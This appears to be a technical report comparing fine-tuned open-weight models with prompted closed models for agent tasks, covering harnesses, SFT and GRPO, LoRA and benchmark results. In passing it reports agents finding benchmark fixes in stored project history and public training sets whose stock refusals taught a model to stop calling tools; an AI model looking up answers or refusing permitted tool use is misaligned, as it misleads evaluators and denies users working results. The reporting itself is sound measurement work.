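# Fine-tuning an open model or prompting a closed one for agent tasks

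## What exactly is being compared?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. One continuation is enough to answer a simple question, but many tasks involve looking something up, acting on the result, and checking that the action worked. For these tasks, developers connect the model to tools and run it repeatedly until the task ends, and a model used this way is called an agent.

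Companies commonly get a good AI agent in one of two ways. They can download an open model, train it further on their own task, and run it. Or they can pay for access to a larger closed model from a firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and write careful instructions for it. Developers disagree about which works better, and the published results seem to support both sides. Much of the disagreement comes from people measuring different things.

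### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that a $60 kettle arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop's agent has three tools, which verify the customer's identity, process a refund, and send a confirmation. The same three tools appear in a sample task in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*.

Ordinary software combines the shop's rules, a description of each tool and the customer's message into one text and sends it to the model. The model outputs a structured request to verify the customer's identity. The model can't run tools itself, so the software runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the text back. The model then outputs a request to refund $60. The payment system returns an error because the order number is missing a digit. The software adds the error to the text, and the model outputs a corrected request, which succeeds. The fourth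 pass through the model produces the confirmation, and the fifth produces a closing message with no tool request, so the software stops.

The software around the model is called the harness (some researchers say "scaffold"). As Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, the harness decides what text the model sees at each step, carries out tool calls, handles malformed output and errors, shortens the record when it grows too long, and stops the run. The model keeps no memory between steps, so it can use earlier results only if the harness includes them in its next input. A test score therefore measures the model and harness together, even when a leaderboard lists only the model's name.

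A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task, including every action and tool result. It differs from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by announcing a successful booking, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Good trajectories also serve as data for one kind of training.

### Open and closed, prompting and fine-tuning

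A model's parameters, or weights, are a very long list of numbers that store what it has learned. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained parameters are publicly available. The owner of a closed model keeps the parameters private and lets customers send text in and get text back. PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open-source and open-weight AI?* explains that the Open Source Initiative reserves the stricter label "open source" for models whose makers also open up the training data. Open weights are enough for this comparison because anyone who has them can continue training the model.

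Prompting means changing the text the model receives without changing its weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only instructions, and a few-shot prompt adds worked examples. In the refund case, a prompt might explain the shop's returns policy and show two past refunds that went well.

Fine-tuning changes the model's weights. The shop would train the model on many refund cases, either by having it reproduce the actions in good trajectories or by letting it attempt cases and rewarding the successes (the next section explains both). In this report, "base model" means the open-weight model before fine-tuning. Elsewhere, it often means a model that hasn't yet learned to follow instructions.

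A model's training distribution is the range of tasks, tools and feedback it was trained on. If the shop trains its agent on three tools and later adds a fourth for store credit, the agent is working outside that distribution, and its old score may no longer hold. A closed model's training distribution is far wider, but only the owner knows what is in it.

### The four arms

Researchers borrow the word "arm" from medical trials, where it means one of the groups under comparison. A complete comparison of the two routes has four, all attempting the same tasks:

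1. the closed model with a good prompt
2. the open base model with a good prompt
3. the open model after fine-tuning
4. the closed model after fine-tuning, if its owner allows that

Hardly anyone runs all four. What a reader loses depends on which one is missing.

*AgentFloor* (2026) compares sixteen open-weight models with OpenAI's GPT-5, and none of the models is fine-tuned. The results show the gap between the open models and GPT-5 before any fine-tuning. They don't show whether fine-tuning would have closed that gap on the tasks where GPT-5 led.

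The reverse case is a comparison of fine-tuned models with their own base models. In *DCAS*, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026) compare four fine-tuned coding models this way, but test no closed model by itself on the same tasks. Their figures show in some detail what training added, but not whether a buyer should train a model or rent one.

Leaving out the base model is a subtler mistake, because the result looks complete. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 62 points on its coding index to Composer 2.5, a model that the software company Cursor tuned for its own product, against 66 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The firm also reported a gain of 14 points over Composer 2, the previous version of the product, but that gain measures Cursor's progress between two releases. These scores don't show how much of the 62 came from Cursor's training, or how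 much the underlying model would have scored with a decent prompt. When a tuned model wins a comparison that omits its base model, the training may have contributed very little.

*On the Effects of Data Scale on UI Control Agents* (2024) is an early comparison of several approaches to building agents that operate phones. It covers zero-shot prompts, few-shot prompts and models tuned with LoRA, a low-compute method that trains a small add-on to the weights. Even this comparison wasn't quite equal, because the researchers saved money by running every few-shot prompt, and some of the zero-shot ones, on a sample of 500 steps from the full test.

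The fine-tuned closed model is the option researchers can least often include in a comparison, and including it is getting harder. According to CSET's *The Use of Open Models in Research*, closed services generally don't allow customised fine-tuning. OpenAI allowed it for some models, but one developer complained in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* that the only choices were variants of GPT-4.1 for training on examples and o4-mini for training by reward, both well behind the company's best. OpenAI stopped accepting organisations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and its remaining customers can't start new training jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned models already in service will run only until OpenAI retires their base models. Microsoft has extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for its current customers, as davevoutila (2026) announced in *Announcing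 extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, but those models date from 2024.

Without a fine-tuned closed model in the comparison, a win for the tuned open model doesn't show whether openness helped, because the closed model might have gained just as much from the same training. This hardly matters to a company choosing what to do next month, since it can't buy that option anyway, but it matters a lot to anyone who wants to explain the result.

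The surveys have omissions too. Chowa, Alvi and colleagues (2025), in *From Language to Action*, compared seven earlier reviews of language-model agents and marked none as covering how prompting and fine-tuning affect the agents.

### Lift and gap

The comparison uses two differences between scores on the same test. The lift is the fine-tuned model's score minus the base model's. The gap is the prompted closed model's score minus the base model's. The fine-tuned model outscores the closed one only if the lift is larger than the gap.

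As an example of the rule, suppose the shop's open base model handles 40% of refund cases correctly and fine-tuning raises that to 70%, a lift of 30 points. If the best closed model handles 65% with a good prompt, the gap between it and the base model is 25 points. The lift is 5 points larger than the gap, so the tuned model wins.

A few months later, the closed model's owner releases a new version that handles 75%. The shop's agent has not changed, so its lift is still 30 points, but the gap is now 35. The shop's agent has gone from 5 points ahead to 5 behind.

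Lift exceeds gap exactly when the tuned model beats the closed one, so a reader who only wants the winner can skip the base model. The base score is still worth measuring because the gap and the lift change for different reasons. The gap changes whenever somebody releases a better open or closed model. The lift is the improvement from the shop's own data and effort, so it's the number to look at when deciding whether to train again. Suppose a new open model handles 55% of cases untrained, which shrinks the gap to 20 points. The shop then needs a lift of more than 20 points to beat the closed model. Its old data produced a lift of 30 on the weaker model, but a stronger model leaves fewer easy failures to fix, and the shop can only find out whether the lift is still large enough by retraining.

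A margin of 5 points is also close to what chance produces. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an experiment on SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real software issues, in which the scores of one unchanged agent varied by up to 6 points over ten runs. Liu and Han estimate that 445 tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. With 45 tasks, a difference of a dozen points shows up only about half the time. Many agent tests have fewer than 445 tasks, and many authors run them once.

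### What can tilt the result

Even with the right arms in place, a few choices can decide the winner before anybody runs anything.

The comparison depends partly on which test is used and who wrote it. Cursor builds CursorBench from real sessions in its own product, the work it tuned Composer for. Cursor hasn't rigged the test in its own favour, since Composer 2.5 scores 56.1% in the version 3.2 table, behind 33 other entries. It also discloses that an earlier snapshot of its code ended up in the training data of a rival on the list, Grok 4.5, which gave that model an advantage of unknown size. Tests can also leak answers more directly. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, which tests repairs to large codebases, a project's stored history can contain the fix the agent is supposed to write. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) removed that history and restricted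 network access, and the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its "extra high" setting fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A gap between models on the original test could partly be a difference in how much they looked up answers.

The harness is the most disputed item. Zhang and colleagues argue that for long tasks it often matters more than the choice between leading models. They point to Claude Opus 4.5, which scores 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Liu and Han's evidence is more useful here because they also measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They tested seven models in three harnesses and repeated runs for every model, five of them in all three harnesses. No harness led consistently, and most of the differences they could bound were within 5 points. Switching harnesses changed about as many task results as rerunning the same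 one. Some pairs of model and harness were exceptions. For example, one harness trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

With fine-tuned models, however, the choice of harness can distort the comparison. Thangarajah and colleagues tested the open model Qwen3-32B and SWE-Lego, a version of it that others had tuned on trajectories from a harness named OpenHands. SWE-Lego scored 23.6 points higher than the original model in OpenHands (52.6% against 29.0%), 21.0 points higher in Claude Code, and 29.6 points higher in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness. In a fourth harness, OpenCode, it scored 10 points lower because it wrote its tool requests in a format that OpenCode couldn't read. Testing only in OpenCode would have suggested that the training did harm. Either side can benefit from running in a familiar harness. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer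 2.5 trailed the top closed models when they ran at high effort in their makers' harnesses, but beat the same models in Cursor's.

Most closed models, and a growing number of open ones, also have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much computation the model spends before and between actions. On CursorBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 52.6% at low effort and 67.2% at maximum. Composer, the tuned model, scores 56.1%, so whether it beats Sol depends on a setting that an author may not mention. More effort usually helps on average, though Sun and colleagues found that models failed at high effort on some tasks they had solved at low effort, about as often as chance alone would produce.

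On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, Sun and colleagues found that the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. In the Artificial Analysis test, the closed models that beat Composer 2.5 by 3 or 4 points cost $4.10 and $4.82 per task, compared with $0.44 for Composer's fast version and $0.07 for the standard one. Whether the closed models did better overall depends on how much the extra points are worth. Turn limits also affect the comparison because they cap how much work a model can do. In *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights*, Garg, Gottumukkala and colleagues (2026) ran 26 models on a computer-security task. The leading open and closed models tied at the benchmark's published turn limit, but the open-weight models took the highest scores when the limit was relaxed.

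Release dates also affect the comparison. Testing a newly tuned model against a closed model from last year makes the gap look smaller than it is, and tuning an old open base model makes it look larger. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) audited 18,574 papers that evaluate language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields, and found that the median paper tested models well behind the best available at the time. That result depends on estimated test dates, because only 18.4% of the full-text papers gave one, and the lag was much smaller in the few hundred papers that gave a date and could be scored. In medical research, *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) found that the average age of the newest model family named in a study rose from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen in mid-2026.

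Old comparisons also become impossible to repeat once the closed model is withdrawn. OpenAI will shut down GPT-5, the closed model in *AgentFloor*, on 11 December 2026, though the sixteen open-weight models will still be available to download.

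## How is an open model trained to act as an agent?

Most teams follow the same five steps to train an agent. They choose an open-weight model, collect trajectories, discard some, train the model on the rest, and test it in the harness they plan to deploy. The choice of base model and data often affects the score more than the training algorithm does, though papers tend to focus on the algorithm.

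### Collecting and filtering trajectories

Trajectories usually come from a stronger model, called the teacher. The team runs the teacher on thousands of tasks and records everything it does. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an open model for mathematics and search, describes using two teachers, the closed Claude Opus 4.6 and the open GLM-5.2, on tasks in a computer terminal, with at most 64 steps per attempt. When a teacher submitted its work, a test script checked the result. The developers kept 11,653 of Claude's 11,944 attempts, including 8,488 that had passed the check.

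People can also supply trajectories by doing the task while software records their actions, but that is slow. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the model's own attempts instead, partly because good trajectories are hard to get at scale. The model tries each task several times, and a program scores the results.

Training only on successful attempts, the obvious choice, may be a mistake. *Terminal-World* (2026) trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on 5,700 trajectories of terminal tasks. Removing the failed attempts hurt performance more than shrinking the dataset did, possibly because the failures came from harder tasks and showed more recoveries from errors. Training the model to avoid the failed trajectories hurt performance even more. The value of failed attempts probably depends on the length of the task, since a failed attempt at a forty-step job can contain dozens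 of sensible steps, while a failed attempt at a short task like a refund consists mostly of the mistake.

### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives a probability to every possible next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes recorded trajectories and adjusts the weights so that the tokens in them become more probable. Training minimises this quantity:

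loss = −(1/N) · Σₜ mₜ · log p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here yₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model gives it, given all the earlier tokens. The mask mₜ is 1 for tokens that count toward the sum and 0 for the rest, and N is the number that count. A recorded token adds 1.61 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 0.2, and 0.22 if training raises that probability to 0.8.

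In the kettle refund, the mask is 1 for the agent's tool requests and messages, and 0 for the shop's rules, the customer's message and whatever the tools return, including the payment error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the standard rule that only the assistant's own text counts towards the loss. The model still takes the tool results as input because its next action depends on them.

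Without the mask, the model would also learn to predict what its tools return. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, warns that it would then memorise the contents of particular databases. The refund agent might learn to write "identity verified" itself. When training by reward, the model would also be rewarded or penalised for text it didn't choose.

*ZeroSearch* (2025) tested the mask on a small model that answers questions using search results. The model averaged 36.1 over seven question sets with the mask and 34.5 without it, and its scores on two of the sets did not change. The gain is small enough that a missing mask would be easy to overlook in a single test score.

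A team can also mask some of the agent's own steps from the loss. In *ATLAS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark up to 30% of the steps in each trajectory as critical, such as forming a plan or correcting an error, and computed the loss on those alone. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 trained this way averaged 65.9 on ten environments from the training data, against 60.5 when trained on every step. The base model scored 27.7 and a prompted GPT-4 Turbo 67.3, so the training closed 38.2 points of the 39.6-point gap. On four environments outside the training data, it closed 11 points of a 45-point gap.

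### Reinforcement fine-tuning

The teacher's trajectories cover only the situations the teacher got into. If the trained model makes a mistake the teacher never made, it has no example to follow. In reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT), the model attempts the tasks itself, so it trains on the situations its own behaviour produces.

Jin and colleagues' system is a simple case. The model answers factual questions with a search tool, and each attempt ends when it gives an answer or runs out of permitted actions. The reward is 1 if the answer matches the correct one exactly and 0 otherwise. Training then maximises

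E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward r for a trajectory y on a task x. The second penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, usually the one training started from. KL measures how far two sets of probabilities differ, and β sets the size of the penalty.

This leaves the question of which tokens deserve the credit for a success, since one reward covers a trajectory of thousands of tokens. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for pass-or-fail rewards:

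advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model attempts the kettle refund eight times and succeeds twice. The rewards average 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token the model wrote in the two successful attempts and lowers the probability of those it wrote in the other six. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a success counts for more when successes are rarer.

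GRPO also limits the size of each update. Its objective multiplies the advantage by the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, and it stops rewarding changes that move this ratio outside a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. For a token that had a probability of 30%, the objective stops improving once the probability rises above 36% if the attempt succeeded, or falls below 24% if it failed.

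This is a crude way to assign credit. In a failed attempt, the model may have verified the customer correctly before refunding the wrong amount, and the update makes the correct verification less likely too. Over many attempts the error tends to cancel out, because correct verifications appear more often in successes than in failures. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often needs far more attempts per task than earlier methods, since each attempt is compared only with the others in its group.

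If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. RFT therefore needs tasks the model can already do some of the time, which is one reason teams usually run SFT first.

### LoRA and continued pretraining

SFT and RFT can update all of a model's weights, but this takes a lot of memory. LoRA needs far less because it trains only a small add-on. For each large weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where W stays frozen and training changes only B and A, two thin matrices. A 4,000-by-4,000 matrix holds 16 million numbers. If the shorter side of B and A, called the rank, is 16, they hold 128,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. A higher rank lets the add-on capture more task-specific detail.

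How closely LoRA matches full training depends on the training method. *SRPO* (2026) reports that LoRA reached 97.8% of the accuracy of full training on contest mathematics with 1.3% of the trainable parameters, using a method in which the model learns from its own attempts. The same paper cites earlier work in which LoRA trailed full training by 13% after large-scale SFT. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, reports that LoRA performs about as well as full training under reinforcement learning, even at very low ranks. The proposed explanation is that reinforcement updates need less capacity. That seems reasonable, since a pass-or-fail reward contains much less information than a teacher's full trajectory. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) provides some support, citing studies that found reinforcement learning changes a model's internal representations less than SFT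 does.

Unlike these methods, continued pretraining uses large amounts of raw text or code from the domain. The model learns to predict every token, with no tasks, tools or mask. DeepSeek's researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model further on 120 billion tokens of mathematical web text, along with ordinary text and code. The mathematical text alone was about 800 times as much data as a set of 10,000 agent trajectories, which can come to about 145 million tokens. They also trained the model with GRPO, and the finished model scored 51.7% on a test of competition problems, close to GPT-4 at the time. They credit both the web text and GRPO, so the score doesn't show how much the continued pretraining achieved by itself.

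### The first comparison: FireAct

*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) was the first broad comparison of prompted and fine-tuned agents. An earlier comparison appeared in the 2022 paper that introduced ReAct, a format in which the model alternates written thoughts, actions and tool results. In that paper, a fine-tuned model with 62 billion parameters beat a prompted model from the same family with 540 billion on a question-answering test.

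Chen, Shu and colleagues also used HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and gave the models a Google search tool. They trained the open Llama-2-7B on 500 successful trajectories from GPT-4. Its accuracy on 500 test questions rose from 14.8% with a few-shot prompt to 26.2% after training, the 77% relative increase that people often quote.

Fine-tuning closed 11.4 points of the 27-point gap to GPT-4, which scored 42.0 with the same style of prompt. The most quoted result for fine-tuning therefore comes from a model that still scored far below its teacher. The larger Llama-2-13B rose from 21.2 to 34.4, above the 31.4 of a prompted GPT-3.5.

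FireAct is also one of the few studies to test both open and closed models with prompting and with fine-tuning, which was possible because OpenAI sold fine-tuning for GPT-3.5. The tuned GPT-3.5 scored 39.2, ahead of every tuned open model. Its gain over prompted GPT-3.5 came from the training and did not depend on open weights.

More varied data helped on some tests. When the team trained GPT-3.5 on three question sets and added reasoning-only trajectories to those that use search, its score on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, rose from 55.5 to 72.9, but its HotpotQA score barely moved, from 39.2 to 39.6. Adding the reasoning-only trajectories made the CodeLlama models worse, so the right mixture depends on the base model.

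The gains in robustness were clearer. When the search tool returned a random, irrelevant result half of the time, prompted GPT-3.5 lost 28% of its score and the tuned version lost 5%. The tuned model probably did better because the GPT-4 trajectories it was trained on included useless search results and examples of how to continue after them.

The tuned model also needed no worked examples in its prompt, which cut the time per question from 9.0 seconds to 2.7. It cost slightly less per question, even though OpenAI charged eight times as much per token for tuned models. The study covers only one kind of task and one tool.

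### A current recipe: OpenThoughts-Agent

In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) published a complete training recipe, including the data, after more than 100 controlled experiments. In each of the main data experiments, they built a set of 10,000 trajectories in a particular way, trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B on it, and compared scores on three tests of terminal and software work.

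The source of the training tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources, the trained model's score on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified ranged from 0% to 32.3%. A source that was good for one test was often mediocre for another. Training on artificial bug-fixing tasks gave the top score of 32.3% on the SWE-bench tasks, but only 6.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line jobs. Training on questions from a forum for computer users gave 13.3% on the SWE-bench tasks and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench. A mixture of the four best sources gave the most balanced results.

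GPT-5.3-Codex was the strongest of the five candidate teachers on these tests, but its student scored 3.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 8.6% for the student of GLM-4.7, an older and weaker open model. Training on longer trajectories also helped. Keeping only those with at least five turns raised the average score by 3.5 points over a random selection with the same total number of tokens.

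Adding more attempts at the same tasks stopped raising scores at around 32,000 trajectories. Scores rose again after the team rewrote one set of 997 problems into more than 21,000 variants. *Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) also reports steady gains from more data, with scores on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench rising from 28 at 8,000 verified trajectories to 35 at 50,000.

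For the final model, the team trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 GLM-4.7 trajectories. Training took about five hours on 24 multi-GPU machines. The table compares the trained model with its base model and with Qwen3.5-9B, a newer and much smaller open model that the team tested without further training.

| Test | Qwen3-32B (base) | After training | Lift | Qwen3.5-9B, untuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 29.1 | 54.0 | 24.9 | 49.0 |
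| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line jobs) | 7.5 | 26.2 | 18.7 | 19.9 |
| Aider Polyglot (code in six languages) | 28.9 | 32.4 | 3.5 | 30.1 |
| BFCL (correct tool requests) | 68.3 | 85.9 | 17.6 | 79.4 |
| MedAgentBench (medical records) | 6.8 | 47.8 | 41.0 | 47.6 |
| GAIA (general assistant questions) | 9.7 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 24.9 |
| FinanceAgent (company filings) | 9.3 | 44.0 | 34.7 | 48.0 |
| Average | 22.8 | 44.8 | 22.0 | 42.7 |

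Training raised the average score by a large margin, 22 points, and the trained model beat the previous best model built from open data, Nemotron-Terminal-32B, which averaged 40.9. But the untuned Qwen3.5-9B came within about 2 points of the trained model with less than a third of its parameters, and the untuned Qwen3.5-27B averaged 57.8. Raoof and colleagues used the older Qwen3 to keep their experiments comparable. A company doesn't have that reason, and would have done better to use Qwen3.5-27B untuned than to train Qwen3-32B. The researchers didn't test any closed models, so their results don't show how the trained model compares with them.

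They tried reinforcement learning only at 8 billion parameters, using an algorithm closely related to GRPO with eight attempts at each of 64 tasks per update. Applied directly to Qwen3-8B, it raised the average on the three development tests only from 2.7% to 3.6%. Applied after a round of SFT, it raised the average from 15.1% to 21.7%. The base model succeeded so rarely that there was little to reinforce.

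*Tmax* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI, is a training recipe built around reinforcement learning. Its 9-billion-parameter model scored 33% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 26.2% for the 32-billion-parameter model in the table. Raoof and colleagues say Tmax builds on Qwen3.5. If the 9-billion-parameter version started from the untuned model that scored 19.9% in their tests, training raised the score by about 13 points, though the two teams' test conditions may differ.

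The last step is testing the model in the harness that will run it, because its published score may not hold there. OpenSWE-32B, one model in Raoof and colleagues' comparison, had a published score of 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified. They measured 44.0% on a 100-task sample, using settings that its developers had sent them. They couldn't fully explain the difference, and the developers hadn't released their test harness.

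### What ends up in the weights

A trained agent can differ from its base model in several ways, and the training methods aren't equally good at producing them.

Output format is the easiest part to teach, and SFT is the natural method. In the FireAct experiments, Llama models couldn't learn the ReAct format from 100 or 200 trajectories but could from 500, while GPT-3.5 did well with 100. In the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, Verma (2026) says that SFT teaches form, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards teaches judgement.

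Training can also break a model's tool requests. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) studies a method in which a teacher grades each token of a model's own attempts. When the researchers stopped grading the markers that open and close a tool request, 4,424 of 15,441 requests contained invalid code. When they kept only the feedback that raises a token's probability, 88% of the well-formed requests named tools that didn't exist.

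The tools' behavior is harder to write down. The refund system might reject an order number with a missing digit, or return an empty result when it is busy. A model can learn this behavior through SFT if the trajectories include such errors, which is a reason not to filter the trajectories too strictly. RFT can also teach it if the training environment has the same faults as the real one.

SFT also works well for teaching the order of steps in a procedure, since the teacher's trajectories show them in sequence. In *Terminal-World*, the researchers removed the step-by-step guidelines from the instructions before training the student on the trajectories. Leaving the guidelines in made the student substantially worse, perhaps because it learned to follow them instead of learning to plan. A shop that wants to stop sending its returns procedure with every request should also leave it out of the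 training examples.

Trajectory training is a poor way to teach domain knowledge. A few hundred refund cases can teach an agent to look up a warranty, but they contain few facts about kettles. On MMLU, a test of school and professional knowledge, GPT-3.5 with a plain prompt scored 68.6, and the best fine-tuned FireAct agent scored 65.8. Continued pretraining is meant to add knowledge, but it needs far more text than most companies have. Giving the agent a search tool is usually cheaper.

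Both SFT and RFT affect when the agent stops. An SFT model copies the length of its examples. Mixing short, reasoning-only trajectories into FireAct's training data cut the average number of rounds from 3.2 to 2.7, and mixing in long ones with reflection steps raised it to 3.8. RFT can make attempts longer or shorter, depending on what earns the reward. Raoof and colleagues used the same RFT recipe on two sets of tasks. After training on short programming puzzles, the agent took 32% more turns on software repairs. Of 100 repair tasks, it solved 18 that it had failed before training and failed one that it had solved. Training on freelance-style jobs shortened its attempts by 11%.

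Later in the puzzle run, the agent's reasoning grew longer and it made fewer useful tool requests, until about 80% of attempts ran out of time and the average reward dropped from 0.51 to 0.14. The team released a version it had saved before the drop.

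## Does fine-tuning win on narrow tasks with fixed tools?

Fine-tuning an open model should have its best chance of beating a prompted closed one on tasks like handling refunds, routing calls and searching one company's documents. The tools rarely change, the same procedure recurs, and someone can check whether the result was right. Training improves small models on these tasks, often by a lot, but in public tests it seldom lifts them past the best closed model. The clearest wins come from companies that train on their own traffic and grade the results themselves.

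### Why narrow work suits training

Most refund requests resemble earlier ones, so a model trained on last year's cases has seen something close to nearly every case it will handle. This isn't true of a general-purpose assistant, which people can ask for anything.

The examples also accumulate without extra effort, because the agent produces a trajectory every time it runs. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich et al., 2025) gives 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for tuning a small model. A shop with 300 refunds a day would collect 10,000 in about a month, though it would have to remove customers' personal details before training on them.

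A program can grade most of these cases, for example by checking whether the refund is in the payment system. The shop can therefore discard bad trajectories before SFT and score the model's own attempts in RFT. No comparable check exists for whether an apology was gracious.

Finally, training can replace long instructions that a prompted model has to read again at every step. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou et al., 2026) studied a home-automation agent whose prompt for controlling devices averaged about 28,000 tokens, because it listed everything the agent could switch on or off. A shop can train its returns policy into the weights, but a list of devices has to stay in the prompt because it changes whenever somebody adds a device.

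### Function calling

Function calling, the narrowest agent skill, means writing a correct request to a tool, with the right function and the right values in the right format. Researchers claimed early on that small trained models had caught up with large prompted ones at this. In 2023 a Berkeley team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, Gorilla, on API documentation and reported that it wrote API calls more accurately than GPT-4. *ToolLLM*, from the same year, trained LLaMA to use more than 16,000 real web services and reported results comparable to ChatGPT's. Its test has become less reliable because the services behind it kept changing. *AgentFloor* cites a rerun in which only 44.4% of the calls still worked.

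The Berkeley group also built the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which became the standard test. Willison (2024) reported in *Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard* that in March 2024 the group's Gorilla was the only non-proprietary model in the top ten. The test now covers single and parallel calls, requests that the model should decline, and tasks with several dependent steps. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* that leading models excelled at single-turn calls but still struggled with memory and long sequences.

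Open models now handle single tool calls without task-specific training. In *AgentFloor*, the untuned Gemma 4 26B passed 100% of the runs that needed one tool, and GPT-5 passed 97.8%. There is no gap to close on such tasks, so the only possible benefit of fine-tuning is a smaller or faster model. On chains of two tools, Gemma passed 73.3% and GPT-5 passed 82.2%, but with 45 paired runs the difference could be due to chance.

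Training has more room to help in longer exchanges. *UniToolCall* (2026) reports that training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score by 23.2 points on single-turn tasks with strict scoring. On BFCL's multi-turn tasks, 50.0% of the trained model's conversations were still free of errors by the second turn, compared with 3.3% of the untrained model's. Despite this large improvement, the trained model was still a poor agent. When one wrong call failed the whole conversation, almost every model in the study scored 0%.

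Fine-tuning can also help only slightly, or make a model worse. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers trained an add-on for a small open model and raised its multi-turn BFCL score from 21.9 to 26.6. Another version of their recipe raised the overall average from 68.7 to 70.0. They also found that widely used public training sets contain stock refusals, which taught the model not to call tools at all and lowered its score on one part of BFCL from 88.0 to 31.4. Filtering out the refusals brought that score back to 84.8, still lower than before training. The researchers note that they would have missed the damage if they had tested only on their own tasks.

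### Customer service and AgentScaler

In customer service, an agent must hold a conversation and follow a rulebook as well as make tool requests. Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, maintains τ-bench, a test in which the agent talks to a simulated customer of a shop or an airline and changes records in a database. Its successor, τ²-bench, adds telecoms support.

Fang, Cai and colleagues at Alibaba (2025), in *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling*, trained open models for this kind of work and compared them with their base models and several closed ones. Their method, AgentScaler, generates simulated workplaces for the agent to practise in. They collected more than 30,000 APIs and grouped those with compatible inputs and outputs into over 1,000 domains. For each domain they generated a database, and code for every tool that reads or changes it. Then they drew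 a plausible sequence of tool calls, turned it into a customer's request, and had an agent work through the request with a simulated customer.

The researchers knew the correct final state of the database for each task, so a program could discard any trajectory that ended in a different one. For tasks that only look things up, the program kept a trajectory only if its calls exactly matched the planned sequence. The researchers deliberately kept trajectories in which a tool returned an error but the agent still reached the right result. They trained the model with SFT in two stages, first on general domains and then on the target ones, and used no reinforcement learning.

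They trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. The table compares the largest with its base model and the best closed model on each test. ACEBench is a separate test of tool use.

| Test | Base model | After training | Lift | Best closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 67.8 | 70.4 | 2.6 | 78.3 (GPT-5) | 10.5 |
| τ-bench airline | 48.0 | 54.0 | 6.0 | 52.0 (o3) | 4.0 |
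| τ²-bench retail | 58.8 | 70.2 | 11.4 | 81.1 (GPT-5) | 22.3 |
| τ²-bench airline | 58.0 | 60.0 | 2.0 | 64.8 (o3) | 6.8 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 26.3 | 55.3 | 29.0 | 96.7 (GPT-5) | 70.4 |
| ACEBench (English) | 67.2 | 75.7 | 8.5 | 78.2 (o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 11.0 |

Fine-tuning raised the open model's scores on all six tests, but put it ahead of the closed model on only one, the airline tasks, by 2 points. Even that win is doubtful. The untuned 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 already matched o3 on those tasks, scoring 52.5, so the test may not separate these models well.

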